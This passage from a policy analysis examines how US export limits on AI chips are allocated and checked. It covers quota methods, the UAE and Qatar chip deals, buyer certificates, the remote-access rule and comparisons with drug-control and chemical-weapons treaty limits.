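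The EU discourages inflated requests in several ways. No one may apply for more than the whole quota, and for some of the most contested products a trader's past imports limit its request. Applicants also put down a deposit, which they lose in proportion to the share of the licence they don't use. A deposit of $1,000 a chip would give A some reason to be honest. If it asked for 30,000 chips, received 15,000 and could sell only 10,000, it would forfeit $5 million. But A might find buyers for the extra 5,000, so a deposit only discourages exaggeration that would leave a firm with more licences than it can use.

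When US Customs and Border Protection expects a quota to fill at once, it accepts no entries before noon Eastern time on the opening day, so importers in Los Angeles and New York have the same chance. It treats all entries filed at the opening as simultaneous and prorates the quota if they exceed it. Here, too, no importer may claim more than the whole quota. Under that limit, A's request for 30,000 chips would be cut to 25,000, and A would get 13,889 instead of 15,000. Importers also normally have the goods at the port when they file, so they would have to ship more goods to exaggerate a request. Goods that miss the quota can be kept in a bonded warehouse until the next period. That may work for cheese, but an AI chip would be badly out of date after a three-year wait.

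Agencies often mix methods. The US Department of Agriculture gives some dairy import licences to firms with a history of importing, distributes others by lottery, and lets exporting countries' governments name the importers for the rest. BIS could use a lottery for the last licences under a cap. A lottery would not require BIS to judge the firms, though an applicant could still improve its odds by filing through subsidiaries.

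The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Import Licensing Procedures comes closest to setting common standards. It applies to import licences, so it would not govern a cap on chip exports, but it includes useful rules that BIS left out. A government must publish the size of a quota and its opening and closing dates, and where applications have a closing date, traders should have at least 21 days to apply. Officials should normally decide within 30 days if they handle applications as they arrive, and within 60 if they consider them together. They should take into account whether an applicant used its earlier licences and, if not, why. They should also leave a reasonable share for new importers and issue licences for quantities large enough to be worth trading.

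BIS published the size of the allocation and the years it covered. It set no application window or special deadline for its decisions, and said nothing about newcomers. Under the general procedure for US export licences, agencies have 90 days to decide an application or pass it up to the president, and this period can be paused while they wait for information.

If a window had existed, BIS could have vetted every customer first and then applied the common ceiling to the orders that passed. A, B and C would have received 8,333 chips each, and any of them could have checked the sum. Windows cause delay, since a buyer that misses one must wait for the next, and most countries would have no shortage to justify that. BIS could have begun with first come, first served and switched to windows as a cap filled up. The EU marks a quota as critical when traders have used 90 per cent of it, but that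 would be too late for a chip cap, because the remaining tenth of 790 million TPP is only 5,000 H100s, less than any of ITIF's three orders. BIS would probably have had to switch when about half the cap was used.

### Sharing by agreement: the United Arab Emirates

The United States has never used any of these methods for a country cap on AI chips. It has instead negotiated with governments over the largest purchases in the Gulf, and the agreement with the United Arab Emirates is the most complete example.

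In May 2025, two days after the Trump administration announced that it would drop the diffusion rule, Malay Mail (2025) reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The agreement would run at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology firm, would get a fifth of the chips, or 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle that might build data centres in the UAE. According to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), G42 alone could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal.

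Even if all 500,000 were H100s, one year's imports would be ten times the old three-year cap. If they were GB300s, they would total about 30,000 million TPP, or 38 times the cap. The 2025 rule offered to double a country's cap in return for its government's assurances, but that would have made no real difference at this scale.

BIS at first licensed far fewer chips than the 400,000 a year meant for American companies. TechInformed reported that it licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips after the UAE committed to invest a matching amount in the United States. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, each billion dollars buys 25,000 chips, so the licences probably covered well under half of the 400,000. The early approvals went to firms such as Microsoft and Oracle and to no Emirati company, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*.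 In November 2025, the Emirati firm G42 got approval for computing power equal to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The Saudi firm Humain got approval for the same amount on the same day.

G42's allowance was about a third of the yearly share in the draft agreement. At roughly 2,100 million TPP, it was still more than two and a half times the diffusion rule's country cap, and more than the 1,582.5 million that the rule would have let a validated company hold in one country at the end of 2025.

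In July 2026 the US government stopped using licences to count chips sold to favoured buyers. A BIS rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets named buyers receive advanced chips without a licence. They include UAE government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) with their subsidiaries. State-owned corporations do not count as government agencies. The rule includes neither the 500,000 chips nor the 20 per cent share, so outsiders have no legal limit to check the UAE's imports against.

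The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep their status. EnterpriseAM noted that BIS had not said whether becoming American meant moving their headquarters, finding an American parent or changing their shareholders. If G42 does become American, the split between American and local firms in the 2025 draft will matter much less, because the main local firm will count as American.

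Other buyers still needed a licence, and the 2026 remote-access rule preserved that arrangement. BIS reviews their applications under a presumption of approval, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and there is no national total above which approval would turn into denial. Listed companies are still subject to the controls on data centres that serve customers from arms-embargoed countries. For example, a listed firm that offers Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP still needs a licence for new chips.

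Qatar's deal followed the same pattern with different proportions. The Commerce Department announced on 23 November 2026 that it had approved 300,000 advanced chips, according to the WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Up to 200,000 are for American-owned data centres in Qatar, and the rest are for QAI, the state-owned AI company. American firms may therefore receive up to two thirds of the chips, compared with the four fifths reported for the UAE. Neither government has published a formula for either figure.

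### Does the government pick winners?

ITIF complained that a cap would put Washington "in the difficult position of picking winners and losers", first by setting each country's cap and then by deciding which firms could use it. In 2025 BIS partly avoided having to choose between countries by giving every capped country the same allocation. Negotiated deals bring that problem back, since a country's supply then depends on what its government can offer.

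Defenders of licensing can answer that export licences exist so that officials can choose. In 2025, BIS said it would consider the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. Most people would want an official to refuse a shell company and approve a bank, even though that means picking a winner.

This works well where buyers differ in risk but poorly where sellers do, because the same Nvidia server in a Brazilian data centre poses the same risk whether A or C delivered it. It also helps little in ITIF's case, where all three customers may have passed the review. If they did, BIS would have no security reason to leave C with half an order unless officials could reliably rank acceptable buyers, and they would have to defend that ranking to whichever firm lost.

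The reasons for the UAE's new access to AI chips went well beyond the security of data centres. BIS cited Emirati export controls and the American control officer stationed there, but also the country's help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes the new access as following dozens of Emirati air strikes on Iran and direct lobbying of the White House.

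According to the same report, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Democrats called this a major conflict of interest, but the White House denied that there was one.

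BIS can lawfully base export decisions on foreign policy, so it may reward an ally. But it published no comparison of the companies it named with those it left out, and nobody outside the government can tell whether a security review alone would have produced the same list. An American cloud company outside the eight has to apply for a licence or ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on a request to join, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Meanwhile, listed competitors can order chips at once. This is a considerable advantage, because before July Microsoft and OpenAI had needed licences that could take months.

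The UAE has no cap, so officials can evidently choose which firms to favour without one. A cap makes the choice harsher because each licence for one firm leaves less room for the others. In the UAE now, Microsoft's purchases do not reduce Oracle's allowance, and BIS could add a ninth American company without removing any of the eight. In ITIF's case, C can receive its full order only if A or B gives up chips. A published method of division would not reduce the shortage, but C could repeat the calculation and check whether BIS had followed the method.

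## Checking a sale when the exporter must do the sum

Under the 2025 country cap, BIS would have kept track of the total, and an exporter would only have had to apply and wait. Under some other BIS limits, the exporter or its customer does the sum, and the result determines whether the exporter needs a licence or how BIS will review its application. The arithmetic is simple, but the company doing it often lacks one of the numbers.

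### Small orders and the buyer's certificate

The small-order exception in the 2025 rule limited each buyer to 26.9 million TPP a year from all sellers together. A seller could not see the buyer's other purchases, so it had to get a certificate from the buyer.

BIS wrote in the preamble that the buyer would use this certificate to confirm that the current order would not take it over the limit, but the regulation required the buyer to certify only that it had not yet reached the limit.

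Suppose a Chilean bank has received 25 million TPP since January and orders 3 million more, about 190 H100s. It can truthfully sign the regulation's certificate, because 25 million is below the 26.9 million limit. It could not truthfully sign the preamble's version, because the order would bring its total to 28 million. The regulation is the binding text, so the seller would hold a valid certificate for an order that takes the buyer 1.1 million TPP over the limit.

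The certificate would not have made the whole shipment lawful, because the exception covered only 26.9 million TPP a year and anything beyond that needed a licence. BIS can fine an exporter up to twice the value of the transaction, even for an unintentional violation. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the order is worth $5.7 million, so the seller could in theory owe $11.4 million because of purchases it did not know about. BIS would probably have been lenient, but a careful seller would have asked the bank for its actual total. It could then have calculated that the bank had 1.9 million TPP left under the limit and offered it fifteen eight-chip servers, or 120 H100s.

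Even the preamble's version fails if a buyer orders from two sellers at once. A buyer that has received 15 million TPP could order 8 million from each of two server makers on the same day. Each order alone brings the total to 23 million, so the buyer might sign both certificates in good faith, but it will have 31 million once both orders arrive. To prevent this, the buyer would have to count what it has on order as well as what it has received.

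The limit also applied to the buyer's whole corporate group. A purchasing manager in Peru might sign without knowing that a sister company in Kenya had already bought 20 million TPP that year. The parent company could add up the two purchases, but the seller had no way to tell whether the manager had asked it.

BIS could have caught some of these cases by comparing sellers' certificates, though sellers had until 30 days after export to send them. According to JD Supra, the 2025 rule also required notice to BIS before shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more. The bank's order of 3 million is just below that.

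An older exception in the US export regulations, for shipments of limited value, is much easier for a seller to check because each exporter counts only its own sales. BIS sets a dollar limit per order for each type of goods, and the yearly limit for one buyer is twelve times that amount. If the limit per order is $5,000, an exporter can send a buyer $60,000 worth of goods a year and check the total in its own ledger. But five exporters can together send that buyer $300,000 worth.

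Cheap goods can be controlled with a separate limit for each exporter because a buyer gains little by using many suppliers. If BIS had counted AI chips per exporter, a buyer with ten suppliers could have received 269 million TPP a year, or about 17,000 H100s. Counting per buyer made the limit meaningful, but it relied on the buyer's word about purchases from other suppliers.

### Shares of one company's computing power

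The 2025 rule also left a company to do the sum for its limits on universal validated end-users, BIS's term for large operators based in allied countries. Each operator could have at most 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the allied group and at most 7 per cent in any one country outside it.

The operator has all the numbers for this sum. Its supplier had to confirm that the operator had the status and obtain its certificate that it would follow the conditions, but never had to see the percentages. Suppose an American operator owns the following, converted into H100s:

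| Location | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,200,000 | 60% |
| Allied countries | 500,000 | 25% |
| Brazil | 120,000 | 6% |
| India | 100,000 | 5% |
| Malaysia | 80,000 | 4% |
| **Total** | **2,000,000** | **100%** |

Seven per cent of two million is 140,000, so the operator seems to have room for 20,000 more chips in Brazil. It actually has slightly more, because every chip it sends to Brazil also increases its worldwide total:

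largest order = (0.07 × worldwide total − chips already there) ÷ 0.93

This gives 20,000 ÷ 0.93, or about 21,500 chips. The operator would then have 141,500 chips in Brazil out of 2,021,500, just under 7 per cent. The 25 per cent limit is not a problem, since only 15 per cent of the operator's chips are outside the allied group.

The operator can break the limit without sending any more chips to Brazil. If it scraps 400,000 old chips in Virginia, its worldwide total falls to 1.6 million and the 120,000 chips in Brazil make up 7.5 per cent of that total. Its American share falls to exactly half, the minimum for an American operator. A drafter who uses ratios has to decide whether a company in this position must remove chips from Brazil or may just stop adding them.

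The order of deliveries matters too. Suppose the operator buys 30,000 chips for Brazil and 200,000 for Germany in the same month. Once everything has arrived, Brazil has 6.7 per cent of the total. If the German chips are late, Brazil has 7.4 per cent until they come. A company can plan around this, but its purchasing staff would have to calculate the ratio from delivery dates as well as orders.

The operator also needs to know which chips count as its own. Large cloud companies rent capacity from smaller ones, and if 100,000 rented chips in Norway counted towards the operator's worldwide total, its limit in Brazil would rise by 7,000. The operator and the company it rents from might both count the same chips, which would raise both companies' limits in other countries.

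A company with good records could manage these problems, and BIS could have compared its figures with the reports that validated companies had to send every February and August. BIS might not have noticed a March breach until August, but the company would have had everything it needed to avoid one.

### Half of what American customers have received

The 50 per cent condition that BIS set in January 2026 for exports to China and Macau applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These include Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as an H100 but more and faster memory. An applicant must submit evidence that exports of the product will not exceed half the amount American customers have received for use in the United States. BIS reviews applications case by case if they include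 this and the other required certifications, and otherwise presumes denial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security worded the condition differently in the preamble and the regulation. In the preamble, it compared shipments of "the product", which suggests counting units. In the regulation, it compared total TPP and counted American shipments from the first commercial delivery to the application date. The two methods give the same percentage for identical chips.

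The regulation defines the same product more narrowly, however. BIS identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, peak power consumption and the speed of its connections to other chips. A version of a chip with a lower power limit could therefore count as a separate product. If American customers had received a million of the standard version and 50,000 of the low-power one, China could receive half as many of each, or 500,000 and 25,000. A chip made only for the Chinese market would have no American shipments, so its limit would be zero.

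#### Four readings of one application

BIS did not state whether an applicant should count its own exports or everyone's, or whether it should include the order it is applying for, and either point can decide the outcome of an application.

Suppose American users have received one million H200s, all sold by Nvidia, including 400,000 that a server maker delivered inside its servers. Nvidia has exported 380,000 to China under its own licences, and the server maker has exported another 70,000 under its own. The server maker now applies to export 80,000 more.

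| What the server maker counts | Exports to China | US shipments | Ratio | Within 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sales, without the new order | 70,000 | 400,000 | 17.5% | Yes |
| Its own sales, with the new order | 150,000 | 400,000 | 37.5% | Yes |
| All sellers, without the new order | 450,000 | 1,000,000 | 45% | Yes |
| All sellers, with the new order | 530,000 | 1,000,000 | 53% | No |

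The last reading best fits the rule's purpose. BIS wrote that its conditions were meant to keep the buying country's advanced computing from overtaking what the United States has or can supply. Counting one seller at a time would not achieve that. Nvidia could export up to half of its million chips and the server maker up to half of its 400,000, for a total of 700,000, because both would be counting the same 400,000 American chips. The regulation's wording also supports including the new order, since the applicant has to show that exports "will be" within the limit.

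On that reading, the server maker can't do the sum alone, because it needs figures for Nvidia's American sales and every other company's exports to China. Nvidia might share its figures to help a customer sell more Nvidia chips, but a rival server maker has no reason to share its own.

Nvidia would also have trouble, though less. Only chips for use in the United States count, and an American cloud company that buys 50,000 H200s in Texas may install some of them in Japan. If Nvidia sells through server makers, it may not know where the chips ended up. Its estimate of a million American chips is then probably too high, and so is the limit for China.

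BIS is better placed to count the exports. The case-by-case policy covers only chips exported directly from the United States, and every such export needs a licence, so BIS could add up the H200s it has licensed for China. Chips sold in the United States need no licence, so BIS depends on companies for the American figure. It promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of what applicants certify, by any methods it thinks appropriate. An independent laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment, but it checks the chips' specifications, not how many have gone to each country.

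BIS expected about 100 extra licence applications a year under this policy and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. That might be enough time to fill in the form, but not to collect sales data from competitors.

The simplest improvement would be for BIS to keep both totals for each product and tell applicants how much room is left. This would be far easier for a handful of chip models than it would have been for well over a hundred countries. The American total for an ageing chip also changes slowly, because customers move on to newer models, so an update every month or so would be accurate enough.

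The policy remained in place after the changes of November 2026. BIS still reviews certain lower-performance chips for China and Macau case by case, according to A&O Shearman, and presumes denial for other exports to embargoed countries. Companies outside the process cannot see how officials have applied the 50 per cent condition, because US law generally requires BIS to keep licence applications and decisions confidential.

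### Renting chips to restricted companies

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them. BIS (2026) says its remote-access rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.

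Just 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are enough to cross that threshold, by the calculation in the National Law Review (2026).

TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips, even though total computing also matters for training a model. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for a year stays just below the threshold and gets 9,000 chip-months of computing. Another that rents 1,500 for one month is well above the threshold but gets only 1,500 chip-months.

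The data-centre operator has the number the exporter needs, since it signs the rental contracts. The exporter must get enough information from the operator to judge whether a licence is needed, and how much it must find out depends on what US law means by "knowledge".

#### What counts as knowledge

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

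Suppose a server maker is about to sell 5,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway. If the operator mentions that a Chinese company has booked 1,000 of them, the server maker has actual knowledge. If the operator advertises the building to Chinese AI companies and asks for manuals in Chinese, and the server maker goes ahead without asking about tenants, BIS could infer knowledge from the warning signs it ignored. Telling the sales team not to ask would make its position worse. But if the server maker asks sensible questions and the operator gives a complete, plausible and false answer, the server maker probably has no knowledge, and the operator is to blame.

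Under this definition alone, it would be unclear whether a seller had knowledge when an operator refused to discuss its customers. BIS removed most of the doubt in a note to the new rule. If a data centre declines or is unable to provide enough information, BIS treats this as a "red flag", or warning sign, and presumes that the seller has knowledge unless the seller resolves the matter before going ahead. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that suppliers can no longer treat a lack of customer information as evidence that they need no licence.

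This approach gives the operator a reason to answer, because it may not get the chips if it stays silent. It works less well against an operator that lies. The seller can compare the answers with public records, but it cannot inspect the rental contracts unless the operator agrees.

#### The customer checks

BIS expects the seller to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and to be able to show it to officials. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

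The ownership test differs slightly from the threshold test. A Singaporean company that is 30 per cent owned by a Chinese investor should turn up in the checks, but its rented chips count towards the 12 million TPP only if its ultimate parent is Chinese. Holland & Knight think BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control without majority ownership, so a careful operator would count the company's chips or get legal advice.

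Sellers already had to look into ownership before November. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to trace a buyer's ultimate beneficial owners, the people or companies that own it in the end. The new checks extend beyond the recipients of the chips to the people who rent them.

Suppose a Canadian software firm rents 20 million TPP in Norway to train a model for a Chinese company. Although the renter is Canadian, BIS counts access provided "for" a restricted company, and in the preamble it included customers that train models for such a company or provide models to it. The operator would therefore have to know what the renter does for its clients. Rental contracts rarely require renters to disclose this, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may need to amend them.

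An ownership check also does not show how much computing power a customer rents. If an operator truthfully reported one Chinese customer, the seller would still have to ask whether that customer rents 8 million TPP or 13 million. Operators can leave out computing power provided only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, as long as the seller reports the arrangement to BIS.

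#### After the sale

A seller judges a sale when it is made, but tenants and the amounts they rent can change later. If a Chinese customer rents 8 million TPP when the servers arrive and 13 million a year later, the seller has done nothing wrong. BIS treats the increase as a new transfer within the country, even though the chips have not moved, and the operator needs authorisation for it. Sellers that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026).

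Treating a change of tenant as a transfer is an unusual use of export law. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The firm also questions whether existing law supports every part of the rule. If a court decided that a change of tenant is not a transfer, BIS would lose its main means of controlling operators after delivery, but would still control the sale of new chips.

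Data centres that were already serving restricted companies when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough, and the agencies can take 90 days to decide on an application, so even an operator that applied on the first day could have no answer by the deadline.

The obligation covers data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, a term BIS did not define. A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect this to include anything above 12 million TPP. An operator at 10 million would have to decide for itself whether it is covered, and BIS warned that operators that carry on without a licence may "face future export restrictions".

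#### One customer and two landlords

BIS counts the access that restricted companies get at one data centre or across linked ones. Data centres are linked if physical or digital networks connect them so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's access across three linked data centres.

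Suppose instead that a Chinese company rents 8 million TPP, about 505 H100s, from an operator in Norway and another 8 million from an unrelated operator in Japan, and that the two data centres are not connected. The customer has 16 million TPP in all, a third more than the new threshold of 12 million, but neither operator has to apply for a licence because each provides only 8 million.

Probably only the customer would see the total. Each operator sees only its own contract. A server maker that supplies both operators might notice the customer's name in both sets of checks, but it has no duty to add the figures, and the total would not trigger a licence requirement even if it did. BIS receives no regular report on who rents what. If the data centres were in Thailand and Brazil, officials would usually have to license the chips anyway and could ask about tenants, but they would need to remember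 the answer from the Thai application when they read the Brazilian one.

The customer might also create the link itself. A company that serves an AI model to the public can keep a copy in each data centre and send users to whichever is less busy, which amounts to replicating data and balancing workloads. BIS could argue that the two sites are now linked and that the combined 16 million TPP needs a licence. The operators could not easily find out that this was happening, because the software belongs to the customer. They would not be breaking the rule if they did not know.

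An older provision may apply to one of the two contracts. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for" a company based in an embargoed country. BIS now says this includes shipments to a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than 50 per cent of the computing power. If the Norwegian data centre has 14 million TPP, the Chinese customer's 8 million is 57 per cent, and new chips for that customer need a licence despite the 12 million threshold. If the Japanese data centre has 100 million, the customer's share is only 8 per cent and the provision does not apply. The customer can avoid both tests by renting small amounts in large data centres.

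BIS could close the gap by requiring each restricted customer to certify its total rented computing power worldwide, as it required small buyers to certify their purchases in 2025. An operator could then refuse a customer that was already near 12 million. But a customer could lie about its other contracts, and the operator would have no second source to check. Catching the lie would take a register of rentals, with reports from operators in every country where the chips are.

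The opposite case is also uncertain. Two unrelated Chinese companies might each rent 8 million TPP in the same data centre. WilmerHale describe the threshold as a sum over all the restricted companies there, which would give 16 million and require a licence. Katten describe it as access for a single company, which would count each 8 million separately and require none. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer consider the question unresolved. The sum seems the better reading, since the threshold refers to access for "companies" in the plural, and an operator that adds them up will avoid breaking the rule by accident.

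### The four limits compared

| Limit | Whose total it is | Who holds the number | What the exporter must obtain | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, 26.9 million TPP a year (2025, never enforced) | One buyer's purchases from all sellers | The buyer's parent company | A certificate from the buyer | The certificate leaves out the current order, or an order with another seller |
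| Universal validated end-users, 25% and 7% (2025, never enforced) | One company's chips worldwide | The same company | Confirmation of the buyer's status and a certificate | The company scraps chips at home, or deliveries arrive in the wrong order |
| H200-class chips for China and Macau, 50% (2026, in force) | Probably all sellers' exports of one product | BIS for exports; the chip maker, roughly, for US shipments | Evidence of both totals | Sellers count the same US chips, or leave out each other's exports |
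| Remote access, 12 million TPP (2026, in force) | Restricted companies' access at one data centre or several linked ones | The data-centre operator | Information about the operator's customer checks | One customer rents from unconnected operators, or the operator lies |

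## How drug-control and chemical-weapons treaties apply national limits

A company checking a sale against a limit often lacks a number that someone else holds. Two treaty systems deal with this by having governments do the checking. One limits how much morphine and other narcotic drugs a country may import in total from all suppliers, and the other limits how much nerve agent and similar poison a country may hold. In the drug system, the importing government must approve every shipment, so it can keep a running total of imports, and the seller needs only that approval.

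### Estimating a country's need for morphine

Governments agreed on import certificates for drugs in 1925 and on yearly national estimates in 1931, and brought both into the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* in 1961. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which runs the system, counted 186 states as parties to the amended version by November 2024. Its thirteen members serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments.

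Each year, every government sends the Board an estimate for each drug. For most drugs, the treaty text in the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1975) gives this sum:

total = medical and scientific use + use in making other products + additions to special government stocks + top-up of ordinary stocks

Suppose Kenya expects its patients to use 100 kg of morphine and its manufacturers to turn another 20 kg into other medicines. It adds nothing to its special stocks. It wants 40 kg in ordinary stocks on 31 December and has 25 kg, so it needs 15 kg more. Its total is 100 + 20 + 0 + 15 = 135 kg.

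The Board can ask how Kenya arrived at the figures. It then confirms the estimate, or amends it with Kenya's consent. If they can't agree, the Board may publish its own figure. It also sets estimates for governments that send none, as it did for 33 countries in 2024. Countries outside the treaty get estimates too, so a trader can't escape the limits by routing drugs through one of them. In 2024 the Board approved more than 3,800 estimates and set 380 itself, according to the International Drug Policy Consortium's *The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) report for 2024* (2025).

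A government that needs more during the year sends a supplementary estimate and explains why. If an epidemic raised Kenya's need by 30 kg and the Board confirmed the new figure, the limit would become 165 kg. Under the 2025 chip rule, by contrast, a capped country could ask for a higher limit only by negotiating security assurances with the United States.

### One shipment through the paperwork

Suppose a Kenyan wholesaler wants to buy 10 kg of morphine from a German manufacturer.

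1. The wholesaler applies to Kenya's drug authority, which approves the purchase and issues an import certificate.
2. The manufacturer sends the certificate to the German authority and applies for an export authorisation.
3. The German authority verifies the certificate, compares the order with Kenya's published total and issues the authorisation. This states the drug, the quantity, both companies, the deadline for shipping, and the number and date of the Kenyan certificate.
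4. One copy travels with the morphine and another goes to the Kenyan government. Customs officers must detain a consignment that arrives without its copy.
5. Kenya writes the amount it received on the authorisation and returns it to Germany. It must also return the document if the deadline passes.

If only 6 kg of the permitted 10 kg arrives, the German authority learns from the last step that traders never used the other 4 kg. BIS's plan for country caps lacked this feedback.

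The German authority still can't see what other countries have sent. If Indian companies have already shipped 130 kg to Kenya, Germany would see only a 10 kg order against a limit of 135 kg, and would probably approve it. That would not break the treaty, which forbids governments only to "knowingly" permit exports above the total. But Kenya's authority also issued the certificates for the Indian shipments. It can add 10 to 130, see that the total would be 5 kg over the limit, and either refuse the certificate or ask the Board for a higher estimate.

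Governments can now exchange these documents through the Board's International Import and Export Authorization System (I2ES). According to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), this reduces the risk of forged authorisations. I2ES also compares each quantity with the importing country's current total and warns officials if the quantity is too large. It can replace paper documents only when the governments at both ends of a sale use it.

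The Board has a separate system, PEN Online, for chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Officials in 169 countries and territories have access to it, and 121 governments require advance notice of exports to them. In March 2025, governments used the system to stop three tons of an ingredient for fentanyl.

### When a country exceeds its estimate

Both governments report the sale. Germany lists 10 kg among its exports and Kenya lists 10 kg among its imports, each within a month of the end of the quarter. The Board then compares the exports to a country with a slightly adjusted limit:

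limit = total of the estimates + amounts the country exported − excess carried over from last year

Suppose Kenya sent 5 kg on to Uganda and had 10 kg of excess left from the year before. Its limit is 135 + 5 − 10 = 130 kg. If the returns show that other countries sent it 150 kg, the Board may notify their governments, which must then refuse further morphine exports to Kenya for the rest of that year. An exporting government may still allow a shipment it considers essential for treating the sick. Trade can also resume if Kenya submits a supplementary estimate that covers both the 20 kg it has over-imported and whatever else it needs. If it needs another 15 kg, it has to ask for 35 kg.

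The stop notice comes too late for orders near the end of the year. An order that crosses the limit in November first appears in returns due at the end of January, when the notice would no longer bind anyone. The Board can then only deduct the excess from the new year's total. For more serious failures, nine of its thirteen members can vote to recommend, but not require, that every government stop trading drugs with the country.

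#### Late and missing reports

Many governments report late or not at all. By 1 November 2024, 158 of the 214 governments that the Board had asked for quarterly trade figures had sent the complete set for 2023, 14 had sent part of it, and 42 had sent nothing. Only 99 governments had met the June deadline for the annual statistics.

Reports from both importing and exporting countries make up for some of this. If Kenya sends nothing, the German and Indian returns still show what those countries shipped there. If both sides report and the figures differ, the Board asks why. It queried 32 countries about mismatches in the 2023 figures, and 21 had replied by November 2024. Most of the explanations were routine, such as clerical errors or an official listing a transit country as the buyer. The Board also asked 18 countries about possible trade above the limits in 2023, and six had replied. These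 checks could come a year or more after the shipments, so they can correct the record but seldom stop a sale.

Limits are looser for psychotropic substances, which include sedatives and stimulants. Governments assess their needs for these substances at the request of a UN council, but the treaty does not require them to. In 2023 the Board found 310 cases of imports above the assessment, in 101 countries and territories, but it knows of only one recent case in which anyone diverted such substances from international trade to illegal buyers.

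The Board credits the estimates system for the low level of diversion, and it may be right, though it is judging its own work. The 310 cases suggest that approving each shipment does more to prevent diversion than the national total does. Diversion may also be low because synthetic drugs are relatively easy to make (INCB, 2026), so a trafficker may prefer a hidden laboratory to a forged certificate. Chip smugglers can't make an H100 in a hidden laboratory, so they would try much harder to get around the paperwork.

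### One tonne of chemical weapons agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets one limit for every state, large or small, just as the 2025 chip rule set one limit for every country it capped. The limit covers "Schedule 1" chemicals, which include sarin, mustard gas and ricin and have few peaceful uses. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, such as testing gas masks.

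A state may have at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time. It may also acquire at most one tonne in any year, counting what it makes, what it receives from abroad and what it withdraws from old weapons stocks. A state that starts the year with 900 kg can therefore acquire only 100 kg until it uses some. If it then uses 500 kg, it can acquire another 500 kg. However much it uses, it cannot acquire more than 1,000 kg that year.

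The treaty sets one limit on the amount a country holds and another on the amount it acquires each year. BIS did not separate the two in 2025, when it described the country cap as a limit on chips in place but counted the licences it had issued. A drafter could follow the treaty by setting one limit on the computing power in a country and another on each year's arrivals.

States may transfer these chemicals only to other members of the treaty, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third state. Both governments must notify the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, at least 30 days before any transfer. The importer's government therefore has to know about each shipment before it leaves. Both governments report each year's transfers again within 90 days of the end of the year, giving the quantity, recipient and purpose.

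#### How the United States can watch its total

BIS also runs the American side of this system for private companies. Its *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals* requires anyone who plans to import or export any quantity of these chemicals to notify BIS at least 45 days ahead and state the amount in grams. Three days' notice is enough for tiny medical quantities of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. BIS replies with the earliest date on which the shipment may go. Since the United States must notify the OPCW 30 days ahead, BIS has about two weeks to pass the notice on.

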